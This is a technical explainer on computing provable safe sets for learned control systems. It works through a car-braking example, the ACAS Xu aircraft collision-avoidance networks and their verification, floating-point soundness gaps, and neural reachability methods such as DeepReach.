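# Limits of computing provable safe sets for high-dimensional learned systems

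## Safe sets and the two ways of proving them

In control theory, a safe set is a set of states from which some choice of control keeps a system out of failure for as long as its designers require. A system can be bound to fail well before anything has visibly gone wrong, as when a car is still on the road but going too fast for the next bend. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that seem to violate no constraint now can still lead to states where failure is unavoidable. A proof that a set is safe shows that failure can be avoided from every state in the set, including states that no test has visited.

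Two families of methods are widely used. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set by working backwards from failure. Barrier-function methods start from a proposed set and prove that the system can always be kept inside it. Both work best on systems described by a few numbers. Learned systems are harder because a neural network may supply the controller, the model of the world or the boundary of the safe set, and describing the system may take dozens or thousands of numbers. A system described by two numbers is enough to show how the methods work and the limits of what they can prove.

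### A car and a wall

A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, here the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it, so the state dimension is two. The dynamics are the rule by which these numbers change. The distance d falls at the rate v, and v falls at the rate u, where u is the braking. The control is u, which the driver can set anywhere from zero to a maximum a. Once the car has stopped, the brakes hold it. A disturbance is an influence on the motion that the driver does not choose, such as a downhill slope that reduces the deceleration. For now, there is no disturbance.

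The failure set contains the states the designer has declared unacceptable. Here these are the states with d < 0, in which the front of the car has passed the surface of the wall. A car that comes to rest just touching the wall, at d = 0, has not failed.

A system can be outside the failure set now and still be unable to avoid entering it. For example, a car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has not hit it yet, but will. Under full braking, with deceleration a, a car moving at speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, and weaker braking takes longer distances. The car is therefore safe exactly when v² ≤ 2ad, where d is its distance from the wall. With a = 8 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 25 m, and doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same example with a robot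 instead of a car, and the boundary of the safe set is the same parabola.

Some authors use "safe set" to mean every state outside the failure set, including that of the car one metre from the wall. In the stricter sense, a state belongs to a safe set only if some control keeps the system inside that set from then on, whatever modelled disturbances occur.

### Reachability: computing the set

Reachability analysis replaces the yes-or-no question of safety with a number. The first ingredient is a margin l(x), which is negative exactly when the state x lies in the failure set. For the car, l(x) = d will do. Every way of driving has a worst moment, when the margin is smallest. The value function V(x) is the best worst margin that any control can secure from x. The car's worst moment is the standstill and its best control is full braking, so

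V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a).

At 30 m and 20 m/s, the value is 5 m, which is the gap left once the car has stopped. The states with V ≥ 0 are those with v² ≤ 2ad, so the sign of V identifies the safe set.

For most systems nobody can write V down like this. The general method cuts time into steps, numbered from 0 to N, sets V(x, N) = l(x) at the last one, and works backwards:

V(x, k) = min( l(x), max over u, min over w of V(next state, k+1) ).

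Here w is the disturbance. Read from the inside out, the formula finds the disturbance with the worst consequence for each control, then selects the control whose worst consequence is least bad. It then caps the result at the present margin, because later safety cannot undo a present failure.

The table applies the recursion to the car with one-second steps, N = 4, a = 8 m/s² and no disturbance. It lists the states along the full-braking path from two starting distances. The recursion computes V from the top row down.

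| Step k | State from a start at 30 m | V | State from a start at 24 m | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 m, 0 m/s | 5 | −1 m, 0 m/s | −1 |
| 3 | 5 m, 0 m/s | 5 | −1 m, 0 m/s | −1 |
| 2 | 6 m, 4 m/s | 5 | 0 m, 4 m/s | −1 |
| 1 | 14 m, 12 m/s | 5 | 8 m, 12 m/s | −1 |
| 0 | 30 m, 20 m/s | 5 | 24 m, 20 m/s | −1 |

The full computation also covers every other state and control. If the driver at 30 m coasts for the first second, the car reaches 10 m still moving at 20 m/s. The value of that state is −15, so the maximum over u excludes that choice.

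With only two steps (N = 2), the same calculation would give the start at 24 m a value of 0 and wrongly pass it as safe, because after two seconds the car has only just reached the wall and is still moving. Once the horizon is longer than the 2.5 seconds the car needs to stop, extending it doesn't change the value. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, found the same levelling-off in a model of a race car with five state variables, where the value function settled at a horizon of five seconds.

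The order of the max and the min treats the disturbance as an opponent who sees the driver's choice at each instant before moving. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the wind need not actually react to the driver. One of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst, and the guarantee has to hold against it. If a slope can reduce the car's braking by up to 2 m/s², the worst case leaves 6 m/s², the value function becomes d − v²/12, and the safe distance at 20 m/s grows from 25 m to 33.3 m. Protecting against more disturbances always shrinks the safe set in this way. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) reports the same shrinkage for a learned value function on a similar two-variable system, where the exact answer was available for comparison.

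Reachability gives the largest possible safe set. If V(x) is negative, then by definition even the best control fails under some disturbance, so no safe set can contain x. The calculation also yields the control that achieves the value, which for the car is to brake as hard as possible.

The drawback is having to compute V at every state. The standard method stores V on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the state dimension. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six variables, so later work trains neural networks to replace the grid.

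### Barrier functions: checking a proposed set

The second method starts with a guess: a function h of the state, chosen so that the states with h ≥ 0 might form a safe set. To prove that they do, one must check that the set contains no failure state and that, wherever h = 0, some available control keeps h from falling. These checks suffice because a trajectory can leave the set only by crossing h = 0, where the control can always prevent it.

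*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the second check to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. Barrier certificates date from the 2000s and use this check to prove that a system with no control left to choose stays out of an unsafe region. Control barrier functions came later and require only that a suitable control exists.

For the car, take h = d − v²/(2a). If h ≥ 0 then d ≥ 0, so the set contains no failure state. Differentiating h along the motion gives

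dh/dt = −v + (v/a)·u = −v(1 − u/a).

With full braking, u = a, the right-hand side is zero. Each second the car gets closer to the wall, and its stopping distance shrinks by precisely the same amount. So h holds steady and the set is safe. (The theorem also asks that the slope of h not vanish on the boundary; h changes by a metre for every metre of d, so it does not.)

The argument used no simulated trajectories and no recursion. As Wang and colleagues put it, the method replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on single points. This works only if the guess for h is good, and some natural guesses fail. The plain distance, h = d, fails because if the car reaches the wall with any speed left, d is falling at the rate v, and no braking can change that at that instant. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) attributes this problem to inertia. The guess h = d − v²/20, which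 assumes the car can brake at 10 m/s², also fails because h still falls at a rate of 0.2v under the real maximum braking of 8 m/s².

The function h = d − v²/8, which assumes the car can brake at only 4 m/s², is a valid barrier. The car can always keep h from decreasing, so the set is safe, but it requires 50 m at 20 m/s, when 25 m would be enough. A valid barrier shows that its own set is safe but leaves open whether states outside it are safe. Derajić states that the set a barrier certifies always lies within the maximal safe set. The value function is also a candidate barrier, since it satisfies the barrier condition inside its safe set wherever it has a gradient, and for the car the two methods give the same formula. Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal procedure for constructing a barrier, only procedures for particular kinds of dynamics.

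In practice, engineers apply a slightly different condition across the whole set, not only on its edge. They require dh/dt ≥ −γh for some positive constant γ, though any suitable increasing function of h can replace γh. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall, so it can approach zero but never drop below it. With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the rule permits coasting at 45 m but requires at least 6 m/s² of braking at 30 m and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m.

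A safety filter is a component that enforces such a rule. It lets the driver or an untrusted controller act freely until an action would break the condition, then substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it. A filter built directly on the value function is cruder because it does nothing until V reaches zero and then brakes fully. Wang and colleagues call this the least restrictive design in principle but warn that repeated switching can make the motion erratic.

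The check has to cover every state in the set. For the car, one line of algebra is enough. When h is a neural network, the check becomes computationally demanding, and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the main bottleneck.

### Proof, statistics and tests

Both derivations above are sound, meaning that they never declare a state safe if it is unsafe under the model. A sound derivation can still be inaccurate, as with the barrier that requires 50 m, which rejects some safe states. Much published work on learned systems makes weaker claims, and the words "guarantee" and "certified" are used for both sound results and these weaker ones.

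A statistical guarantee bounds the failure rate over a stated distribution of states, with a stated confidence. The usual procedure is to draw many starting states at random from the proposed set, simulate each one, and count the failures. If a true failure rate of ε would almost never have produced so few failures, the analyst concludes that the rate is below ε. For ε = 1 per cent and a one in ten billion chance of error, about 2,300 runs without a failure are enough. Wang and colleagues used these two thresholds for learned safe sets of a small racing car with seven state variables, and ran a million two-second simulations. With that many runs, the analyst could see more than nine thousand failures and still conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent.

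The braking example shows what such a bound can miss. Suppose a learned boundary sits 4 per cent too close to the wall at every speed, so at 24 m for 20 m/s. If states are drawn uniformly from distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, about 0.9 per cent of those the boundary admits are unsafe, and a large enough sample will confirm a failure rate below 1 per cent. Yet a driver who relies on a least restrictive filter, and brakes only when it intervenes, hits the wall every time, because the filter lets the car run up to the boundary, where all the errors are. The length of the simulation also matters. After two seconds of full braking from 24 m at 20 m/s, the car is at the wall and still moving at 4 m/s, but a two-second simulation would count this as a success.

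An empirical test, which reports what happened when someone ran the system, is weaker still. A hundred runs without failure from random starts are compatible with a failure rate of nearly three in a hundred. Derajić writes that collision-free running "supports, but does not replace, a formal certificate". Tests do catch faults that other measures miss, though. In the race-track study, one hand-designed barrier wrongly admitted few states, with a false-safe rate of 2.35 per cent, but the car that used it as a filter finished only 73 of 100 trials without a collision. Wang and colleagues suspect that the collisions resulted from the smoothing they applied to make the filter fast enough.

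### Three gaps between a proof and the road

The car can still hit the wall even if the safety proof is sound, because the proof concerns a model, a computed set and a written definition of failure, any of which can be wrong.

Model error is the difference between the dynamics in the proof and those of the real system. The proof for a = 8 m/s² certifies the car at 30 m and 20 m/s with 5 m to spare. On a wet road that allows only 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m and reaches the wall at about 6 m/s. The algebra is correct, but the assumed braking is too strong for that road. If the designer had included a disturbance of up to 2 m/s², the proof would have covered the wet road, though not ice, and the car would have had to stay 8.3 m further back at that speed even on dry roads. Ames and colleagues note that if the barrier condition also holds outside the safe set, the controller pulls the system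 back after noise or modelling error has pushed it out. This is only a partial remedy, and it does not help the car. Full braking holds h constant but cannot raise it while the car is moving, so a car that starts braking one metre too close will still hit the wall.

Approximation error is the difference between the model's true safe set and the set that was computed or learned. The boundary at 24 m is wrong even if the brakes deliver exactly 8 m/s², and a car that starts braking there hits the wall at 4 m/s. Errors that exclude safe states reduce performance but harm nobody. In the race-track study, which used a fine grid as the reference, the simplest hand-built barrier had a false-safe rate of 25.5 per cent, largely because its theory assumes unlimited control. With unlimited brakes, a car at any distance from the wall is safe. One neural barrier admitted no unsafe states but rejected many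 safe ones, with a false-unsafe rate of 36.8 per cent. Even a grid solution is exact only in the limit of infinitely fine spacing. A small average error in V does not guarantee an accurate safe set, as Derajić observes, because a slight bias everywhere can shift the line where V changes sign, and only that line determines which states are classed as safe.

The specification gap is the difference between the failure set as somebody wrote or learned it and what people wanted to prevent. If a pedestrian is on the road 20 m ahead of the car and the wall is at 30 m, the car is in the safe set, with a value of 5 m, but will hit the pedestrian at nearly 9 m/s even under full braking, because the failure set includes only the wall. A better model of the brakes or a finer grid would not fix this, since the pedestrian's position appears in neither d nor v. The hand-built barrier with the high false-safe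 rate had a similar gap, as it covered only the edges of the track and left out the speed limits that were part of the task. For a robot that learns about obstacles through its sensors, the failure set changes with what the sensors detect. Derajić builds a learned value function whose safe set can never include an obstacle that the sensors have registered, however badly the network is trained, but has to assume separately that every unregistered obstacle is still far enough away to avoid.

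## Aircraft collision avoidance: from a computed table to neural networks

One line of algebra gave the value function for the car and the wall, but nobody has such a formula for two aircraft on crossing courses. Engineers instead compute the value function state by state and store the results in a table. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family of systems works this way. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, had a successful flight test in 2014. The ACAS Xu table was too large for onboard computers, so researchers compressed a prototype of it into neural networks. Those networks became one of the most popular test cases for neural network verification.

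### How the table is computed

Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes an encounter with seven variables: the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, the intruder's relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can issue five advisories, or instructions: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

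The table holds a score Q(s, a) for every state s on a grid and every advisory a. The scores come from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. In outline, the computation works backwards through

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, negative for collisions and for disruptive alerts, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

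This resembles the recursion for the car, except that it takes a probability-weighted average over disturbances instead of the worst one. An advisory with a high score does well on average but can still lead to a collision if the intruder does something unlikely, so the table does not define a safe set in the strict sense. Julian and colleagues simulated ten million encounters with sensor noise and the table in control, and about 1.5 in every 10,000 resulted in a near mid-air collision.

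The system needs the scores as well as the best advisory. Its sensors are imperfect, so in flight it works with a weighted set of possible states and picks the advisory with the best weighted score. With several intruders, it looks up the scores for each one separately and combines them.

### What a grid costs

A grid with 100 points per dimension and 8 bytes per point needs the following storage.

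| State variables | Grid points | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 MB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²⁰ bytes |

The last figure is 800 million terabytes. Better hardware helps little, because a thousandfold increase in memory makes room for only one and a half more variables. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 64 in six dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

The ACAS Xu table has six numerical variables plus the previous advisory, and it fits in memory only because its grid is coarse. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) give the current resolution in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*: 41 distances, 39 values for each of the two angles, 12 for each speed and 10 for the time to loss of vertical separation. That makes about 90 million states for each previous advisory, whereas 100 points per variable would make a trillion.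 At this resolution, neighbouring headings are on average more than nine degrees apart. Adding a second intruder to the state would add five variables and raise the count to about 7 × 10¹⁴, which is why the system combines separate lookups.

The prototype table used by Julian and colleagues had 120 million grid points and 600 million scores. The original computation produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. The designers cut this by a factor of 180, to just over 2 GB, by dropping points where the scores varied smoothly. That still exceeded the target for certified avionics, which was less than 120 MB. Newer hardware could hold the table, but certifying that hardware is slow and costly.

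### When no algorithm can avoid the cost

A grid is only one method, and a cleverer one might need far fewer points. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that for one broad class of problems no such method exists. Their assumptions are these:

- The state x consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the control u of m numbers between 0 and 1.
- Each step has a cost g(x, u), bounded by a constant K, and the next state y is random with probability density P(y | x, u).
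- Both g and P are Lipschitz continuous, which means that they change by at most K times the largest change in any of their inputs.
- A discount factor α between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of costs at each further step.

The value function here is the lowest expected total discounted cost from each state. An algorithm must approximate it to within ε at every state. The algorithm can do exact arithmetic on real numbers, but it can get information about the problem only by querying the values of g and P at triples (y, x, u), and it may choose each triple based on earlier results.

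In the worst case, the number of questions grows at least as fast as

(1 / ((1 − α)² ε))^(2n+m)

for small ε and α close to 1, up to a constant factor and provided K is large enough. Known grid methods achieve the same rate, so the bound is tight. If some states are always possible next, whatever the present state and control, then (1 − α)² improves to (1 − α), but the exponent stays the same. With six state variables and one control the exponent is 13, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 8,192.

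The exponent is 2n + m because each query specifies a triple containing 2n + m numbers. The proof divides the space of triples into small cells of side δ. An algorithm that makes too few queries leaves many cells unvisited. Within those cells, an adversary can raise P slightly where they lead to low-cost states and lower it by the same total where they lead to high-cost ones. The answers the algorithm received remain correct, so it must return the same output for both versions of the problem. But the two value functions differ, in the easier case by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α). If the difference is more than 2ε, the output is wrong for at least one version. Averaging the error over states, instead of measuring it at the worst state, does not remove this limit, because the two functions differ over a substantial part of the space.

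The theorem concerns expected costs and smooth random transitions, whereas safety analysis by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability concerns the worst moment under the worst disturbance, often with no randomness. The theorem therefore supports only by analogy the view that general reachability problems are exponentially hard. It also applies to computing the value function, not to finding a controller. The original paper extended the bound to finding a near-optimal controller, but Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, withdrew the argument as insufficient, though they still thought the claim was probably true.

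Random sampling may avoid this bound, which holds for deterministic algorithms, as Rust (1996) pointed out in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*. If the controller has only finitely many actions, as ACAS Xu does, a method that samples states at random can require computation that grows only polynomially with the dimension. However, *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* (Bray, 2022) showed that this result requires all but around log(d) of the d state variables to behave like fresh random draws, with little dependence on the past. An aircraft's position one second from now depends almost entirely on its current position and velocity, so the method is of little use here. Random sampling does not help in general when the controls vary continuously either, because the problem then includes ordinary nonlinear optimisation as a special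 case, which Rust notes is exponentially hard even for randomised algorithms.

### Structure that makes large problems smaller

The lower bound describes the worst problem in a class, and many real systems are far from the worst. Suppose two cars, each with its own brakes, drive towards separate walls. Together they have four state variables, so a joint grid with 100 points per dimension has 100 million points. But neither car affects the other, so the joint value function is the smaller of the two cars' value functions, and two grids of 10,000 points give the exact answer. If the cars must also avoid each other, failure depends on both positions at once and this shortcut no longer works.

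Decomposition splits a system into smaller parts and computes a safe set for each. Bansal and colleagues describe an exact version that works even when the parts share some states, controls or disturbances, and report results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. Near hover, a quadrotor's ten variables separate into two groups of four for horizontal motion and one group of two for vertical motion. At 100 points per dimension, grids for the three groups would take about 1.6 GB in total, compared with 800 million terabytes for the full grid. When the parts interact too strongly for an exact split, engineers can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in another. The resulting safe set is sound but smaller than necessary, because the calculation allows for combinations that cannot occur.

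Bansal and colleagues describe methods for handling several vehicles that compute safe sets for each pair, then use a higher-level rule to choose which conflict each vehicle should avoid. One of these methods guarantees safety for three vehicles, a case that direct calculation could not handle.

When the dynamics are linear, the generalised Hopf formula turns computing the value at a single state into an optimisation problem, which a computer can solve without knowing the value at any other state. This avoids storing a grid, but each new state needs its own calculation. If the problem is convex, a search that keeps improving cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best overall. Rust reports that the number of function evaluations needed for convex optimisation grows only linearly with the dimension. Linear systems with quadratic costs are easier still, because they can be solved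 with matrix algebra.

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) lists further methods for polynomial and monotonic dynamics. ACAS Xu already simplifies the problem by using the relative position and heading of two aircraft. In two dimensions, this reduces the number of variables from eight (two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for each aircraft) to five (two relative position coordinates, one relative heading and two speeds).

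### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues reduced the storage needed by training a neural network to reproduce the table. The network takes the state as input and returns five scores, so the aircraft stores only the network's parameters. Its roughly 600,000 parameters took 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

In many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, so even a small error in the network's scores can change the advice. The researchers therefore penalised the network more heavily for underestimating the score of the best advisory or overestimating the scores of the others. This raised the share of turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent.

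The single network was also about 50 times slower than the table, which mattered because the system may have to evaluate hundreds of states within a second when up to 30 intruders are nearby. The researchers split the data by previous advisory (five values) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has about 11,000 parameters, and only one runs for each state. Total storage hardly changed, and the running time fell slightly below that of the table.

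After further adjustments, the 45 networks produced a simulated near-collision rate of 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table, so the compression did not increase the rate. A state-by-state comparison by Boniol and colleagues was less favourable. Five of the networks agreed with the operational tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it is a turn. The networks date from an early prototype, so some of the disagreement may come from later changes to the tables rather than approximation error.

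Boniol and colleagues also showed that the tables can be compressed without approximation. A binary decision diagram represents a table as a chain of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, and stores identical parts only once. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many parts are identical. Each 944 MB table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, with the same advisory at every grid point. The saving comes partly from discarding the scores, so the diagrams cannot handle several intruders in the way the full system does. They also do not reduce the original computation, because the full table must be computed before it can be compressed.

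### Proving properties of a single network

Simulation can cover millions of encounters, but a network accepts a continuum of inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements about all of them. Each of the 45 networks they studied has 300 hidden units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Fixing which units are in the zero state makes the network linear, so standard methods can solve it, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. Their algorithm, also called Reluplex, avoids trying them all. It starts from the linear constraints, temporarily allows some units to violate the zero rule, repairs them one by one, and splits into two cases only when repair fails to fix a violation.

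To prove a property, the algorithm searches for an input that violates it. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that networks always return "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never return it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs could not alter the advisory.

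These results covered networks an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle, but none of them shows that the aircraft will miss each other. The proved properties describe what the controller does in a given state, and safety depends on where the resulting motion leads. In the car example, suppose someone proves that the controller always brakes fully when the wall is within 40 m. At 30 m/s, a car with maximum braking of 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop. If it starts braking at 40 m, it hits the wall at about 16 m/s, even though the controller satisfies the property.

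ACAS Xu can fail in more ways than the car. A proof that a network outputs a turn when the intruder is directly ahead does not show that the turn is early enough or in the right direction. A second later, the system may switch to a different network, which may output the opposite turn. Even proving the same property for all 45 networks would not rule out these failures, because the property does not describe how the aircraft moves between advisories.

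It is also unclear whether the chosen properties are the right ones. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the Reluplex work against the operational tables, and four failed on at least one of the five tables. Katz and colleagues had verified the properties on only some of the networks, and the tables may have changed since. Still, if the reference system violates a property, either the system has a fault or the property misstates what people want. A proof about the network cannot close this specification gap.

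### Putting the aircraft in the loop

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the whole loop, in which the networks steer the ownship, the aircraft move, and the networks receive the new state a second later. The analysis favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The failure set contained all states in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

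Verifying the networks and the motion together is hard, so Bak and Tran first modified the system to round each state to a grid before passing it to a network. This turns the network into a lookup table with finitely many entries, and finding its output requires only running it. They then worked backwards from collisions:

1. They divided the failure set into about 1.27 million pieces, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory and whether the vertical gap was closing.
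2. For each piece, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given that advisory.
3. They ran the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and kept only the states where a network would have issued that advisory.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, in which case the collision could not happen, or until they reached a legitimate starting state.

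The method usually found a route to collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original system, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the ownship was moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice flipped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. The two numbers describe the same direction, but a network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

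Simulation would have struggled to find the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at constant vertical separation and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. All involved an ownship flying slower than about 450 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at over 880 feet per second. When vertical separation was changing, simulation found fewer than one collision per ten batches. The overall collision rate can also hide serious faults, because a system that prevents many collisions may still cause a few new ones.

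The same method produced a proof under narrower conditions. Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, used a finer grid, and showed that the rounded system had no collisions. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The result does not cover the original system without rounding, and it could not be extended much below 1,000 feet per second, because they found a collision in the original system at 964. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second, so two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second can pass through the 1,000-foot-wide failure zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets slightly would account for the time between checks, but they did not do this.

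Today's tools handle larger networks, but the divide between the two kinds of question remains. The yearly competition VNN-COMP mostly tests statements about the inputs and outputs of single networks. The ACAS Xu networks are among its long-standing benchmarks, alongside much larger image classifiers. ARCH-COMP has a category for networks in a control loop, which includes a quadrotor with twelve state variables, twice as many as a grid can usually handle. The tools manage this many variables by starting from a small box of states and enclosing all possible trajectories from it over a few seconds. This can prove that the box is safe for that time, but it does not compute the safe set. Covering a large operating range with such boxes brings back the growth in computation that made grids impractical. Bak and Tran found the same restriction in earlier forward analyses of ACAS Xu, which covered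 only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but an aircraft's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add the terms in a network's sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. In ACAS Xu, the best two scores are often close, so a slight difference can change the advisory.

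Rounding errors can also affect verification programs. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Bak and Tran warn that rounding can make some network verifiers unsound. Jia and Rinard (2021) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They searched near the edge of what a verifier had certified and found inputs for which the network, when run, violated the certified property.

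A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding in the cautious direction. Szász and colleagues (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough, because such a verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, which the deployed network does not use. They built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of operations on the machine that runs them, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the difference. They designed these networks to fool verifiers, so the result does not show how often a normally trained network would violate its proof. But a deployed system is proved safe only if the proof covers the arithmetic of the machine it runs on.

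A finite table allows a more direct check. Boniol and colleagues turned their decision diagrams into program code and compared its output with every entry in the corresponding table. Engineers could do the same for a network that receives only rounded inputs, by running every possible input on the aircraft's own hardware. This is practical with 90 million states per table. Ten variables with 100 values each would give 10²⁰ inputs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 3,000 years.

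## Reachability with neural networks in 10 to 80 dimensions

The designers of ACAS Xu computed a table and then compressed it, so the size of the grid still limited how many variables they could include. Since 2020, researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate the value function directly, without a table, for systems with 10, 13 and 80 state variables. Nobody can compute the approximation error exactly for systems this large, so the researchers offer a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

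### Training a network on the equation

As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion for the car becomes a differential equation:

min( ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), l(x) − V(x, t) ) = 0,

with V = l at the final time T. Here f gives the rates at which the state variables change, and ∇V lists the slopes of V in each of them. The first term is therefore the rate at which V changes along the motion when both sides play their best. Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero. Either the value holds steady along the path, or the worst moment is now and V equals the present margin.

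For the car and a long horizon, V = d − v²/(2a) passes this test, because V stays constant under full braking and l − V = v²/(2a) is never negative. A wrong guess leaves a remainder, called the residual. At 20 m/s, with true maximum braking of 8 m/s², the residual is −4 for the over-optimistic guess d − v²/20 and +20 for the over-cautious guess d − v²/8. The over-cautious guess fails the equation but is still a valid barrier, so the equation is a stricter test than the barrier condition.

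*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Each training iteration draws 65,000 random states, computes the residual at each, and adjusts the network to make the residuals smaller, so the correct values don't have to be known in advance. Over 100,000 iterations, training samples 6.5 billion states, whereas a grid with 100 points for each of ten variables has 10²⁰.

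A network can have a small residual and still be wrong, because a constant function that lies below every margin also satisfies the equation. Only the condition at the final time rules this function out. Bansal and Tomlin therefore train the network first at the final time, where V = l is known, and then gradually extend the time interval backwards. They also build the network from sine functions, because the residual depends on the network's slopes. With the usual units, which replace negative sums with zero, the network is piecewise linear and its slopes jump from one piece to the next. In a test with three variables, networks with other kinds of unit had errors about ten times as large as the sine network's.

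That test was a chase between two vehicles, and training took 16 hours. When the same chase was posed with six variables, training took 17 hours and gave about the same accuracy. In a nine-variable problem with one pursuer and two evaders, the network found positions from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. Safe sets computed separately for each pair of vehicles miss these positions. Bansal and Tomlin still do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general. They suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simple structure that a network can exploit, which would be compatible with Chow and Tsitsiklis's worst-case lower bound.

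### Why a small average error is not enough

In the three-variable chase, the learned value function had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ compared with a fine grid, and the vehicles collided at a distance of 0.25 m. A network would have the same mean squared error if it overestimated the value by 0.25, the full collision distance, on one state in every 625 and was exact everywhere else. It would classify any of those states as safe if they were on the unsafe side and within 0.25 of the boundary. For larger systems there is no grid to compare with, so the researchers see only the average residual, which measures the error in V less directly.

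In practice the errors cluster. For a single car avoiding an obstacle, Lin and Bansal stopped training a network early and found its unsafe errors concentrated around one heading. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, examined a fully trained network for the two-vehicle chase and found it visibly worse when the vehicles faced each other.

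Hofgard also proved a convergence theorem. If a sequence of networks drives the training loss to zero, then the largest error in V over any bounded region goes to zero too. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The loss measures the worst residual over all states and times. DeepReach normally uses an average.
- The equation has a unique solution whose slopes exist everywhere and change gradually.
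- The controls, the disturbances and the rates of change are bounded, and trajectories stay within a bounded region.

The smoothness assumption excludes some of the problems that DeepReach was built for. With three vehicles, the margin is the smallest of the three pairwise distances, so it is not smooth where two pairs tie for closest. V equals the margin at the final time, so no smooth solution exists.

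The larger problem is that the theorem holds only in a limit that no training run reaches. It gives no rate of convergence, which Hofgard leaves to future work, so a final loss of 0.01 implies no particular bound on the error in V. Even with a known rate, bounding the error would require the worst residual over all states, and sampling finds only the worst among the states drawn. A companion theorem shows that networks with arbitrarily small loss exist, but not that training will find one.

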